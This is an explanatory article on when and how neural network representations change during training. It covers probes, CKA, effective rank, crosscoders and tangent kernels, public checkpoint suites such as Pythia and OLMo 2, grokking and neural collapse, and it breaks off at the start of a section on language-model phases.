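# When and why learned representations change during neural network training

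## What is a learned representation, and what counts as a change in it?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, usually from random starting values, until the function gives useful outputs. To produce an output, the network turns each input into a series of intermediate lists of numbers, which are its internal representations of that input. These representations are learned in training rather than designed by hand, and they keep changing throughout training, sometimes steadily and sometimes in short bursts between long periods of little change.

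The timing matters in practice because some of the patterns a network learns are unwanted, such as a stereotype about a social group or a photographic background that happens to correlate with the right answer. Knowing when such a pattern forms and whether later training affects it could help people prevent or remove it.

### How a small classifier trains

Take a network that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Its input x is a long list of pixel values. The first layer computes weighted sums of those values, adds an offset to each, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function σ, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero:

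h = σ(Wx + b)

The numbers in h are the layer's activations. Each later layer does the same to the activations of the layer before it, using its own weights. The last layer, the readout, turns the final activations into a score, s = v · h. A positive score means "waterbird" and a negative one means "landbird".

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A standard way to compute it is to convert the score into a probability for each label and take the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Large language models use the same loss. As Trott explains in *How a model got its weights*, they predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and their loss is high when they gave a low probability to the token that came next.

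For each weight w, the training program works out how fast the loss on a small batch of examples would rise if that weight rose slightly. This slope is the gradient. A gradient step then moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η · (slope of the loss in w) − ηλw

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, it removes a thousandth of each weight per step, so a weight that does nothing to lower the loss shrinks towards zero. A training run repeats this step thousands or millions of times. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights at one moment of the run, and researchers can use a series of checkpoints to examine the network as it was at different points in training.

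### Which differences count as a change

A representation is the vector of activations that a layer produces for an input, or the set of such vectors over many inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, write this set as a table with one row per example and one column per neuron. Not every change in the table's numbers should count as a change in the representation.

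Suppose a layer of the bird classifier has only two activations. A gull gives (3, 1), a sparrow gives (0, 2), and the readout weights are (1, −2). The scores are 1 for the gull and −4 for the sparrow, both correct. Now turn everything by 90 degrees. The gull becomes (−1, 3), the sparrow (−2, 0) and the readout weights (2, 1). The scores are still 1 and −4. The distance between the two birds is √10 before and after. Every activation and every readout weight is different, and the network still gives the same answers. In general, for any rotation U,

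(Uv) · (Uh) = v · h and |Uh₁ − Uh₂| = |h₁ − h₂|.

The weights that produce h must supply the rotation. They can do this when the layer's last operation is a plain weighted sum. They usually cannot when σ comes last, because σ acts on each activation separately. For example, a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero can never output (−1, 3). In transformers, the networks behind most language models, one can rotate the activations that pass from one block of layers to the next. *QuaRot* (2024) sketches why rotating these activations and counter-rotating the neighbouring weights leaves the output unchanged: the normalisation step in between only divides each vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a different normalisation, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average activation, which singles out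 one direction and breaks the exact symmetry unless one first rewrites the network in an equivalent form.

Doubling the first activation and halving its readout weight would also leave the scores the same, but it would change the distance between the gull and the sparrow. Kornblith and colleagues argue that this should count as a change because it affects later training. Gradient descent is sensitive to scale and, in the simplest linear case, learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so a stretched network would train differently from then on. A fixed rotation would not affect training in this way, at least for networks whose random starting weights favour no direction. Similarity measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) are therefore unaffected by rotation and overall scale but sensitive to other changes in the arrangement of the inputs.

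### Encoded, readable, used

A feature is a property of the input that a representation encodes. For the bird classifier, two obvious candidates are the kind of bird and the kind of background. "The network learned the feature" can refer to three different events, and much confusion about when learning happens comes from treating them as one.

One possible change is that the feature becomes encoded, meaning that the activations carry information about it. To test for this, researchers freeze the network, record a layer's activations for many inputs, and train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the feature from them. The probe's accuracy needs a baseline, because studies reviewed in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) found that probes could recover a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. The pixels already contain the information about the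 bird, and a random layer scrambles it without destroying all of it. So "the bird became encoded at step 5,000" can only mean that a particular kind of probe began to do clearly better than it had on the untrained network.

The feature may also become linearly readable, which means that a weighted sum of activations is enough to recover it. This matters because the readout can compute only a weighted sum. Suppose two activations are each either 0 or 1, and that waterbirds give (0, 1) or (1, 0) while landbirds give (0, 0) or (1, 1). Together, the activations determine the kind of bird, but no straight line separates the two kinds, and the best weighted sum with a cut-off gets only three of the four cases right. If a further layer computes the absolute difference between the activations, the readout needs only a single weight. The further layer puts the information into a form that the readout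 can use, without adding any information about the bird.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, the choice of probe depends on the question. A linear probe tests whether information can be read out linearly, while a probe with layers of its own tests whether it can be retrieved in a more complicated way. Belinkov discusses how flexible probes can score well by memorising their own training examples. Linear probes go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which found that the classes became steadily easier to separate linearly from one layer to the next, although training required this only of the last layer.

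Neither kind of probe shows whether the readout has begun to use the feature to produce the output. The standard illustration is Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting cut-out birds onto water or land backgrounds. According to *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), 95% of the training images of each kind of bird have the matching background, while the test images of each kind are split evenly between water and land. The background is therefore a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The bird is the core feature, which predicts the label everywhere.

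Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a standard image network on a stricter version in which every training bird matched its background. The network's worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it handled worst, was 38.4%, which is worse than random guessing. On pictures of birds against plain grey, it rose to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The first network had clearly encoded the birds, even though its answers on ordinary pictures followed the background.

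Both can be true because, as they also found, the score for a picture is roughly the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. If, to use invented numbers, the bird contributes +1 or −1 and the background +3 or −3, a duck in a meadow scores 1 − 3 = −2 and is classified as a landbird. On grey it scores +1 and is classified correctly. The readout does use the bird but gives it less weight than the background, which suggests that use is a matter of degree. Kirichenko and colleagues also changed how much the readout used the bird without changing the representation. They froze everything except the last layer, retrained that layer on a small set of images in which the background did not predict the bird, and greatly improved worst-group accuracy.

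The Waterbirds network had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on artificial images that paired an easy shortcut with a harder core feature. Some of these networks scored 0% in the worst group, yet a linear probe could still recover the core feature from their activations. The exception was the case in which the shortcut never failed in training and the core feature was much more complex. Gradient training tends to learn simpler patterns before, or instead of, more complex ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. In most of these networks, the simple pattern dominated the output, but the representation still included the complex one.

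The three events need not always come in the same order. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. The network keeps one vector for each patch of the image and one summary vector for the whole. Huang and Chang copied single vectors from the run on one image into the run on another and checked whether the answer changed. In the final layers, linear probes could read the total count from the patches that held shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those patches' vectors had no effect. In the middle layers the probes did poorly, but copying one shape's vector from a two-shape image into a one-shape image still switched the answer from 1 to 2. The evidence comes from 20 pairs of images and one finished network, so it concerns the order of layers, not of training steps. It does show that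 a weak probe score does not prove that a feature is unused.

A network can also stop using a representation it has learned. Some image networks contain neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes later work that found these neurons harm performance and are left over from early training, although researchers had long thought the network used them to recognise the class. Naomi Saphra, a co-author of the paper, says in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that the network performs better if one intervenes during training to prevent these neurons from forming.

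### Plateaus, transitions and their dates

A plateau is a long span of training in which the loss, or another measure, hardly changes. A transition is a span, short compared with the whole run, in which a stated measure of the representation changes by a large amount. A simple way to date a transition is to choose a measure m and a threshold c, and take the first checkpoint t at which m(t) ≥ c. The date therefore depends on both choices. Suppose a linear probe for the kind of bird scores 50% at the start, 62% at step 1,000, 81% at step 2,000 and 92% at step 3,000. A threshold of 60% dates the transition to step 1,000, while a threshold of 90% dates it to step 3,000. A measure of whether the network uses this information, such as accuracy on ducks in meadows, might not change until much later, if at all.

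Real training runs show the same dependence on the measure. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) probed small language models for seven properties of text, including parts of speech and sentiment. Probe scores began to improve around step 1,000, rose quickly until about step 10,000, and then stayed level for most properties, except in the smallest models. The paper also measured the angle between the directions that the probes relied on at one checkpoint and the next. That angle grew until step 1,000, held steady until step 10,000 and then shrank. The scores could rise fastest while the angle held steady because the angle measures how far the representation moves between checkpoints, not how much information about a property it contains.

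A change can be detectable long before it is fastest. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a language model with a billion weights. Its stereotyped preferences rose most steeply within the first 130,000 steps, about 7% of the main training run, but from step 2,000 onwards they already correlated statistically significantly with word associations in the training text. A claim that bias "emerges" at a certain step is hard to assess without knowing whether it refers to the first significant correlation or the steepest rise.

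The loss is a poor guide to what happens inside a network. Trott points out that it averages over many predictions and so blends abilities that a model may acquire at different times. The extreme case is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but performs well on new data only much later.

### The public checkpoint suites

All of these measurements require checkpoints, which companies seldom release for their language models. Most research on the question therefore relies on a few open model families.

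| Suite | Models | Training text per model | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8 sizes, 70 million to 12 billion weights, in two versions each | about 300 billion tokens | 154 per model |
| PolyPythias | 5 sizes, 14 to 410 million weights, 10 runs each | about 300 billion tokens | 154 per run |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights | about 4 to 6.6 trillion tokens | thousands in all |

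*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents a suite of models designed for studying training. All the models in a version see the same text in the same order, and the two versions differ only in whether near-duplicate documents were first removed. Checkpoints are most frequent early in training, when change is fastest. They were saved at the start, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. Pythia has only one run per size, so researchers cannot tell whether a pattern is regular or an accident of that run. PolyPythias adds 45 runs that differ in their random starting weights and in how the text is divided into batches. It stops at 410 million weights because larger runs cost too much.

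OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was built more like current language models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a long first stage of pre-training, mostly on web pages, and then a shorter "mid-training" stage on selected text and mathematics. Further training turns the resulting model into an assistant. Researchers can therefore use the suite to study what the later stages do to a representation learned in the first. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a newer generation of models that is just as open.

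Checkpoints cover early training less well. Yahia and colleagues note that the main run of the smallest OLMo 2 model has only six checkpoints before step 30,000, too few to date changes around step 2,000. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* adds a second run from the same starting weights, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, although Ai2 warns that the two runs do not match exactly. The same step number can also correspond to different amounts of training text in different models. One step covers about 2.1 million tokens in Pythia and in the smallest OLMo 2 model, but about 8.4 million in the OLMo 2 model with 13 billion weights, so by step 1,000 the larger model has been trained on four times as much text.

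## How can a change in a representation be detected and dated?

Dating a change requires computing a number for each checkpoint or pair of checkpoints. A probe tracks one property chosen in advance. CKA and effective rank describe how a layer arranges all its inputs, regardless of what the arrangement encodes. A crosscoder splits the activations into thousands of features and tracks each one. The tangent kernel describes how the network would respond to further training.

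### Probes and the network's own answers

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find properties that someone thought to label. For those properties, it shows when each one became readable, which can be well before the property shows in the network's answers.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, trace part of this gap to the readout. A language model's score for a candidate token is h · w, where h is the final activation vector and w is the token's own list of readout weights. Training changes both, so between two checkpoints the score changes by

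Δ(h · w) = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

We cannot tell from the outputs alone which term is responsible, so He and colleagues tested h directly. After a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is". In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, a linear probe distinguished singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Decoding the same activations with the readouts of other intermediate checkpoints did not improve the choice of verb.

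They also trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. The slower the readout, the further the model's answers lagged behind the probe early in training, though the final losses hardly differed. The models had 31 million weights and each setting was run only once, so the effect may be smaller or larger in big models. Still, when a change in a representation is dated from the model's answers, the date can partly reflect how fast the readout learned.

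A probe needs other baselines besides the untrained network. He and colleagues also ran probes on the words of the prompt alone and on random numbers. A good score on the prompt words means that the surface wording is enough to predict the answer, and a good score on random numbers means that the probe is memorising its examples. In the agreement test, both of these probes scored near chance.

### Linear CKA

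CKA needs no labels, only the activations for the same inputs at two checkpoints. Take the table of activations from each checkpoint, with inputs as rows and neurons as columns, and subtract each column's average from it. For the resulting tables X and Y,

CKA(X, Y) = |XᵀY|² / (|XᵀX| · |YᵀY|)

where |A| is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of A. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is equivalent to listing the dot products between all pairs of inputs, once for each representation, and taking the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A rotation leaves the dot products as they were and rescaling multiplies them all equally, which is why neither affects the score.

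Take four pictures: a waterbird on water, a waterbird on land, a landbird on water and a landbird on land. A layer with one activation that encodes only the bird gives X = (1, 1, −1, −1). A layer that encodes only the background gives Y = (1, −1, 1, −1). Then XᵀY = 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the CKA is 0. Now suppose that the layer keeps the bird in one activation and adds the background in another, giving Z = [X, Y]. Here XᵀZ = (4, 0) and |XᵀX| = 4, while ZᵀZ has two 4s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so

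CKA(X, Z) = 16 / (4 · √32) ≈ 0.71

The layer has lost nothing, but its CKA similarity to its earlier state has dropped from 1 to 0.71. Removing the background again would give the same score, so the score doesn't show whether a layer has gained a feature or lost one. CKA can also barely change when a layer gains a feature. If the background activation is a tenth as large as the bird's, the CKA is above 0.9999, although a linear probe could still read the background without error.

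Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, trained image networks for up to 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, and compared each layer with itself at many pairs of epochs. On the similarity maps, a period of relative stability appears as a block of high similarity, and a transition appears as the edge between two blocks. The edges did not always date a transition clearly. Sharon and Dar marked the boundary between general learning and memorisation by hand because no single mathematical condition fitted all their experiments. They placed the next boundary where the training error, which measures the network's outputs, fell below 0.001, and in some layers the blocks did not line up with it. As a second measure, they trained linear probes on the same layer at different epochs and compared the regions that the probes assigned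 to each class.

### Effective rank

Effective rank counts the directions that a representation uses. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the activation table measure how much it extends along each of its main directions. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, divide each one by their sum to get weights pᵢ, and compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The negated sum is the entropy of the weights. In the four-picture example, bird and background have equal singular values, so the weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the effective rank is 2. If the background activation were a ninth as large, the weights would be (0.9, 0.1) and the effective rank would be about 1.38.

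A related measure, stable rank, divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest of those squares. It can differ widely from effective rank. Suppose a layer has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 0.1. Its stable rank is 1.01, because a single direction dominates, but its effective rank is 20, because the small singular values make up half the sum of all the singular values. Neither measure depends on what the directions encode, so both would stay the same if the layer swapped one feature for another of the same size.

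Gowda and Mittal tracked both ranks through 4,084 small training runs on artificial data and counted a stable rank below 1.5 as collapse. In 27% of the runs, the representation ended with essentially one direction left. Most of these runs were already in that state at the first recorded epoch, so it is impossible to tell from the records when they collapsed or whether training caused it. Runs that collapsed and then recovered usually reached a low loss, but a run can be classified this way only after it has recovered. In a separate analysis limited to earlier epochs, the type of trajectory did predict success.

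### Crosscoders

To see which features appeared or disappeared, which CKA and effective rank cannot show, researchers fit a dictionary of directions to the activations. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few of the dictionary's thousands of directions. Ideally, each direction represents something recognisable, such as plural nouns for people.

Fitting a separate dictionary at each checkpoint does not produce a history of the features. Each fit starts from random values and numbers the features differently, so feature 812 at one checkpoint may be unrelated to feature 812 at the next. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, note that this randomness also makes features difficult to match afterwards. As He and colleagues point out, dictionaries trained from different random starts learn partly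 different features, so some features have no match.

Lindsey and colleagues instead fitted one dictionary jointly to several layers, or to several models. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted this crosscoder to checkpoints. If aₜ(x) is the activation vector for token x at checkpoint t, then

f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜ aₜ(x) + b)

âₜ(x) = Dₜ f(x) + cₜ

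All the checkpoints share the list f(x), which holds one strength for each feature. Each checkpoint has its own encoder Eₜ and decoder Dₜ, and the decoder rebuilds that checkpoint's activations. Feature i keeps its identity because f has a single entry for it, so it responds to the same tokens at every checkpoint. Its direction is column i of Dₜ, which can change from one checkpoint to the next.

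Suppose a feature has strength 2 on some plural noun, and its decoder columns at three checkpoints are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The feature contributes nothing at first, then (0, 2), then (2, 0). In the crosscoder, this is one feature that appeared and later turned by 90 degrees. Under a method that identified features by their direction, it would count as one feature vanishing and another replacing it.

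The length of the column measures how strongly the feature is present. Fitting penalises each feature's strength times this length at every checkpoint, so the length shrinks towards zero at any checkpoint where the feature does not help to rebuild the activations. Ge and colleagues used linear probes to check that column length tracks a feature's strength.

A crosscoder can mistakenly merge unrelated features or split one feature into several. Ge and colleagues argue that merging would make the reconstructed activations less accurate and the features harder to interpret, and their tests found no such loss of interpretability. They did find some splitting among very active features. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one of two models tend to be active very often and to respond to many unrelated things. If the same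 happens between checkpoints, the features that matter for dating, those that seem to appear or disappear, may be the hardest to interpret.

The choice of checkpoints also affects which changes are detected. He et al. fitted a crosscoder to the readout weights of a Pythia model, a method that requires no text, and classed 24% of the crosscoder's features as peaking early and then decaying. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%.

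A crosscoder's decoder shows whether a feature is present, but not whether the network uses it. To measure use, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, estimated how much setting a feature to zero would weaken a model's preference for the correct verb form. They then divided the effect at each checkpoint by the total across checkpoints. For a feature that responds to the word "man", the shares after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training were 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. The model relied on the feature early and late, but hardly at all in between. These shares don't show the size of the effect, since effects of 0.001 and 0.003 give the same shares as effects of 1 and 3.

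### Change in the tangent kernel

The tangent kernel records how training on one example would affect the network's output on another. Let g(x) be the list of slopes of the network's score for input x, one slope for each weight. The kernel is

K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

After a small gradient step on x′, the score for x changes by approximately −η · s · K(x, x′), where η is the learning rate and s is the slope of the loss in the score for x′. In theory, as Ge and colleagues note, the kernel K of an infinitely wide network stays fixed throughout gradient descent. Training then only reweights the network's initial features, which is called the lazy regime. A large change in the kernel's shape is a sign of the rich regime, in which the features change. The cosine between the kernel's entries at two checkpoints measures this change, much as in CKA.

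Consider a network with one hidden activation, h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the score a · h, where x₁ describes the bird and x₂ the background. Its kernel is

K(x, x′) = h(x) h(x′) + a² (x · x′)

Suppose a network receives two inputs, a bird alone (1, 0) and a background alone (0, 1). With a = 1 and both components of w close to zero, each input has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0 with the other, so the network can learn equally fast from either. If training brings w to (2, 0), the bird's kernel value with itself rises to 5, while the background's stays at 1. The cosine between the old and new kernels is about 0.83. A further training step on the bird would change its score five times as much as before.

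The kernel depends on every weight, including those of the readout. If a rises from 1 to 3 while w stays at (2, 0), the values become 13 and 9, and the cosine with the previous kernel is about 0.92, although the hidden activation has not changed for any input. The kernel can therefore change even when the representation does not. Computing the kernel also takes a lot of computation, because g(x) has as many entries as the network has weights, and one needs it for every input in the comparison.

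### The basis and the threshold

Any measure used to find a pattern depends on a set of coordinates. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) tested how much the choice of coordinates affects the estimated date of a change. Sivasankar trained 60 small transformers, 20 for each of three primes p, to multiply numbers modulo p (keeping only the remainder after division by p), and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. All 60 networks grokked.

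Sivasankar averaged each hidden neuron's activation over all inputs that share an answer, which gives each neuron a profile with one number per answer. A Fourier transform then splits the profile into waves of different frequencies. The measure is the share of neurons that have the most common strongest frequency, rescaled so that it is 1 when all neurons have the same strongest frequency and roughly 0 at chance.

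The strongest frequency depends on the order in which the answers are listed. For p = 7, the natural order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. The discrete-logarithm order lists the successive powers of 3 modulo 7, which are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. In this order, multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their positions, counting from zero. For example, 3 is at position 1 and 2 is at position 2, so their product, 6, is at position 3. If a neuron's activation alternates regularly between high and low in this order, its activations in the natural order are high, high, low, high, low, low.

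The structure counted as detected once the measure reached 0.5 and held that level for 500 steps. By this criterion, the discrete-logarithm order revealed the structure before both the natural order and random orders in 59 of the 60 networks. The wrong orders often revealed it only after the network had generalised. For each order, the table gives the number of runs in which the measure met the criterion before generalisation, out of the runs in which it met the criterion at all.

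| Prime | Discrete-logarithm order | Natural order | Random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 19 of 20 | 1 of 18 | 2 of 17 |
| 97 | 17 of 19 | 1 of 11 | 0 of 7 |
| 113 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 17 |

Part of this head start comes from the threshold. At p = 97, 95% of untrained networks scored below 0.24 in the discrete-logarithm order and below 0.05 in the natural order. Reaching the threshold of 0.5 from those levels required a rise of 0.26 in the discrete-logarithm order and 0.45 in the natural order. Sivasankar repeated the comparison requiring the same rise in both orders, and the discrete-logarithm order still came first in at least 16 of 20 runs for every prime. The baseline has to come from untrained networks because random noise can score much lower. In one of the study's six other tasks, the 95th percentile was 0.40 for untrained networks and 0.08 for random noise.

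The measure was nevertheless a poor guide to when a network would grok. The rank correlation between the steps at which structure appeared and the network generalised was only 0.18 across all nine tasks, and −0.08 for multiplication with p = 97. Structure usually appeared before generalisation, but memorisation of the training data did so in all 179 runs that grokked, and by a wider average margin. Anything that changes while a network fits its training data will precede grokking, so an early change in a measure is weak evidence that it has detected the cause. An earlier version of the paper called the signal a causal precursor and a predictor of grokking, but Sivasankar withdrew both claims.

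### Spacing, axes and repeated runs

A change cannot be dated more precisely than the gap between checkpoints. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so a change that took ten steps there could look the same as one that took 400. In He and colleagues' small models, the typical readout feature peaked at step 128, 64 or 32, which were neighbouring checkpoints, depending on the readout's learning rate. Halving the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs to its full value, did not move the observed peak, but a shift of a few dozen steps could have gone unnoticed with checkpoints this far apart.

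Uneven checkpoint spacing also distorts counts. Ge and colleagues used 32 Pythia checkpoints, 20 of them from the first 7% of training, so a statement about "most checkpoints" may describe only a small part of the run.

Logarithmic axes, which Sharon and Dar used for their maps, stretch out early training and compress the rest. Suppose a measure rises at a constant rate over 4,000 epochs. By epoch 400 it has completed a tenth of its rise, but epoch 400 lies 72% of the way along a logarithmic axis starting at epoch 1. The other nine tenths of the rise fit into the remaining 28% of the axis and look like a late surge.

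The choice of threshold can affect the number of transitions counted as much as it affects their dates. In *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, Jithendrakumar (2026) took image networks of 18, 50 and 101 layers, pretrained on ImageNet, and trained them on new images for 50 epochs. Every 5 epochs, Jithendrakumar measured how well each of four blocks of layers separated the classes, and counted a transition whenever any block's score moved by more than 5% of its starting value. Networks with more transitions tended to have lower test accuracy, with a correlation of −0.84 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in 10 classes, and −0.87 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The correlation was much weaker on a harder dataset (−0.45) and on corrupted images (−0.19).

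The correlation mostly reflects network size. On CIFAR-10, the 18-layer network averaged 0.7 transitions and 85.5% accuracy, while the 101-layer network averaged 8.7 transitions and 74.0%. When Jithendrakumar treated the three architectures as separate categories, the correlation was +0.04 on CIFAR-10 and −0.26 on CIFAR-100, neither statistically significant. Measuring every 5 epochs allows at most about ten transitions, so the largest networks "transitioned" in nearly every interval, which is closer to continuous change than to a series of short bursts. Jithendrakumar did not try other thresholds and did not keep the measurements needed to test them.

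Several measures can seem to change together by chance. To test for this, He et al. combined six measures of change in the readout and compared their joint peak with peaks from randomly shifted data. They shifted each series in time by its own random amount, wrapping the end round to the beginning, which preserves the shape of the series but breaks any alignment with the others. The real peak stood out from the shifted versions in the three Pythia models. It did not in the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights (p = 0.12), although it came at a similar fraction of training.

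Dates also vary between seeds (runs with different random starting weights). In eight of Sivasankar's nine tasks, the time from the appearance of structure to generalisation varied more between seeds than the date of generalisation did. A lead time measured in a single run would have looked precise but been of little use for predicting the lead time in the next run.

### Warning of a transition as it happens

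Most of these methods date a change after training has finished. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a signal that researchers could compute during training without labels.

Yang attaches a small clustering model to a layer. It has K movable centres, each surrounded by a bell-shaped cloud of the same width. A number β, the precision, sets the width: the variance of each cloud is 1/β. At first all the centres sit together at the average activation. Yang calculates whether they would stay there if something nudged them slightly apart along a direction in which the activations have variance σ². The curvature of the clustering model's loss for such a nudge is

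(β / K) · (1 − βσ²)

While the curvature of the loss is positive, the loss rises as the centres separate, and they drift back together. Once βσ² exceeds 1, the curvature is negative and the centres move apart, in what is called a bifurcation. This happens first along the direction of greatest variance, where the variance is λ_max, at the critical precision β_c = 1/λ_max. The warning signal is the ratio β/β_c = β · λ_max, which exceeds 1 when the activations are more spread out than a single cloud of precision β would be. If λ_max is 4, the critical precision is 0.25. At β = 0.1 the ratio is 0.4 and the centres stay together, while at β = 0.5 it is 2 and they separate.

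β can change during training because the clustering model learns it, and λ_max can change because the network does. The date of the crossing therefore also depends on β's starting value, which Yang deliberately set low, and on how fast the clustering model learns. The ratio can also rise because activations grow overall, even if no new structure forms.

Yang tested the ratio on image networks that learn without labels, on small transformers that grok modular addition, and on sparse autoencoders. In the transformers, the ratio passed 1 at around step 37 under the standard settings, and the networks generalised at around step 8,900. Without weight decay, the ratio passed 1 at the same time and later reached a higher value, yet none of the three runs generalised within 50,000 steps. Yang reads the crossing as the point where a network becomes able to grok, with weight decay then setting the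 delay. But if so, the useful part of the forecast comes from the weight-decay setting, which the experimenter knew before training began.

In the "feature lottery" result, Yang trained sparse autoencoders for 20,000 steps on the activations of a frozen Pythia model, so only the autoencoders' features changed during training. For each feature, Yang took the 100 tokens that activated it most and measured its purity, the share of those tokens that belonged to their most common part of speech, such as nouns. A feature with no preference would have a purity of about 0.22. The 10% of features with the highest purity at step 1,000, 5% of the way through training, ended with an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the lowest 10%.

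The rank correlation between early and final purity was similar across three seeds, at about 0.41. It was close to zero before step 200 and reached 0.88 by step 10,000, so much of the ranking still changed after the 5% mark. Both the ranking and Yang's date for the onset of the change, step 261, require part-of-speech labels. The label-free ratio does not itself identify which features will end up pure.

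Yang came closest to testing a live warning in an experiment that trained some image networks under altered settings. In two of the altered runs, the ratio diverged from a normal run's at epoch 2, about eight epochs before the accuracy of the networks' clusters did. One of these networks ended up worse than normal and the other better, so the early divergence did not show whether anything was wrong. Yang ran each setting once, chose the thresholds after seeing the results, and left a proper count of false alarms to future work.

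A real-time test would fix the measure, the alarm threshold and the predicted event before the runs begin. It would compute the measure only from training up to the alarm, and apply the rule to new runs with many seeds, including runs in which no transition occurs. The results would be the numbers of hits, misses and false alarms, and the error in steps for each predicted date. Comparing these with the results for predictors that need little computation, such as the training loss, the weight-decay setting or the average date in earlier runs, would show whether measuring the network's internals improved the predictions.

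## In what stages do representations change during ordinary training?

### Image classifiers

Image classifiers change in lasting ways within a few hundred training steps. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, found that by then the weights depended so heavily on one another that new random weights with the same signs could not replace them.

The grouping of images develops more slowly. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, looked for dense clusters in the representations of a 152-layer network that classifies ImageNet photographs. During training, the network's output scores first separated animals from objects, and clusters for individual classes developed only gradually. Doimo also found sudden changes in which images lie near each other, but between layers of the trained network rather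 than during training. Most of this regrouping happens in a few layers close to the output. Animals and objects separate at layer 97, and the final classes separate around layer 140.

A classifier's representations keep changing after it stops making errors on its training images. The representations of images in the same class move towards the class average, and the class averages spread out until every pair is the same angle apart. Papyan, Han and Donoho named this neural collapse in 2020. With K classes, and with the overall average subtracted, the cosine between any two class averages approaches −1/(K − 1). For ten classes this is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. For the bird classifier's two classes it is −1, so the averages for waterbirds and landbirds end up at opposite points. Differences within a class, such as the background behind a duck, shrink towards zero.

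A broader claim about late training has not held up. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued in 2017 that networks first fit their data and then enter a compression phase, in which each layer sheds information about the input that does not help to predict the label. *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe and colleagues, 2018) showed that the compression phase depends on the nonlinearity. The networks that showed compression used tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Researchers estimate information by sorting activations into bins. Suppose two inputs give weighted sums of 1 and 2. Their tanh values, 0.76 and 0.96, fall into different bins if each bin is 0.1 wide. If training multiplies the weights by four, both values exceed 0.999 and share a bin, so the estimated information falls although the activations still differ. A function that only replaces negative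 numbers with zero would keep the sums apart, at 4 and 8. Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in networks with that function, and these networks could still perform well on new data.

### Three phases of effective rank in language models

Many different tokens can follow the same text, so a language model never fits its training data as completely as an image classifier can. Its representations still go through distinct stages. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured effective rank throughout the pre-training of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. They ran each checkpoint on 15,000 passages of web text and recorded the last layer's activations at the final token of each passage.

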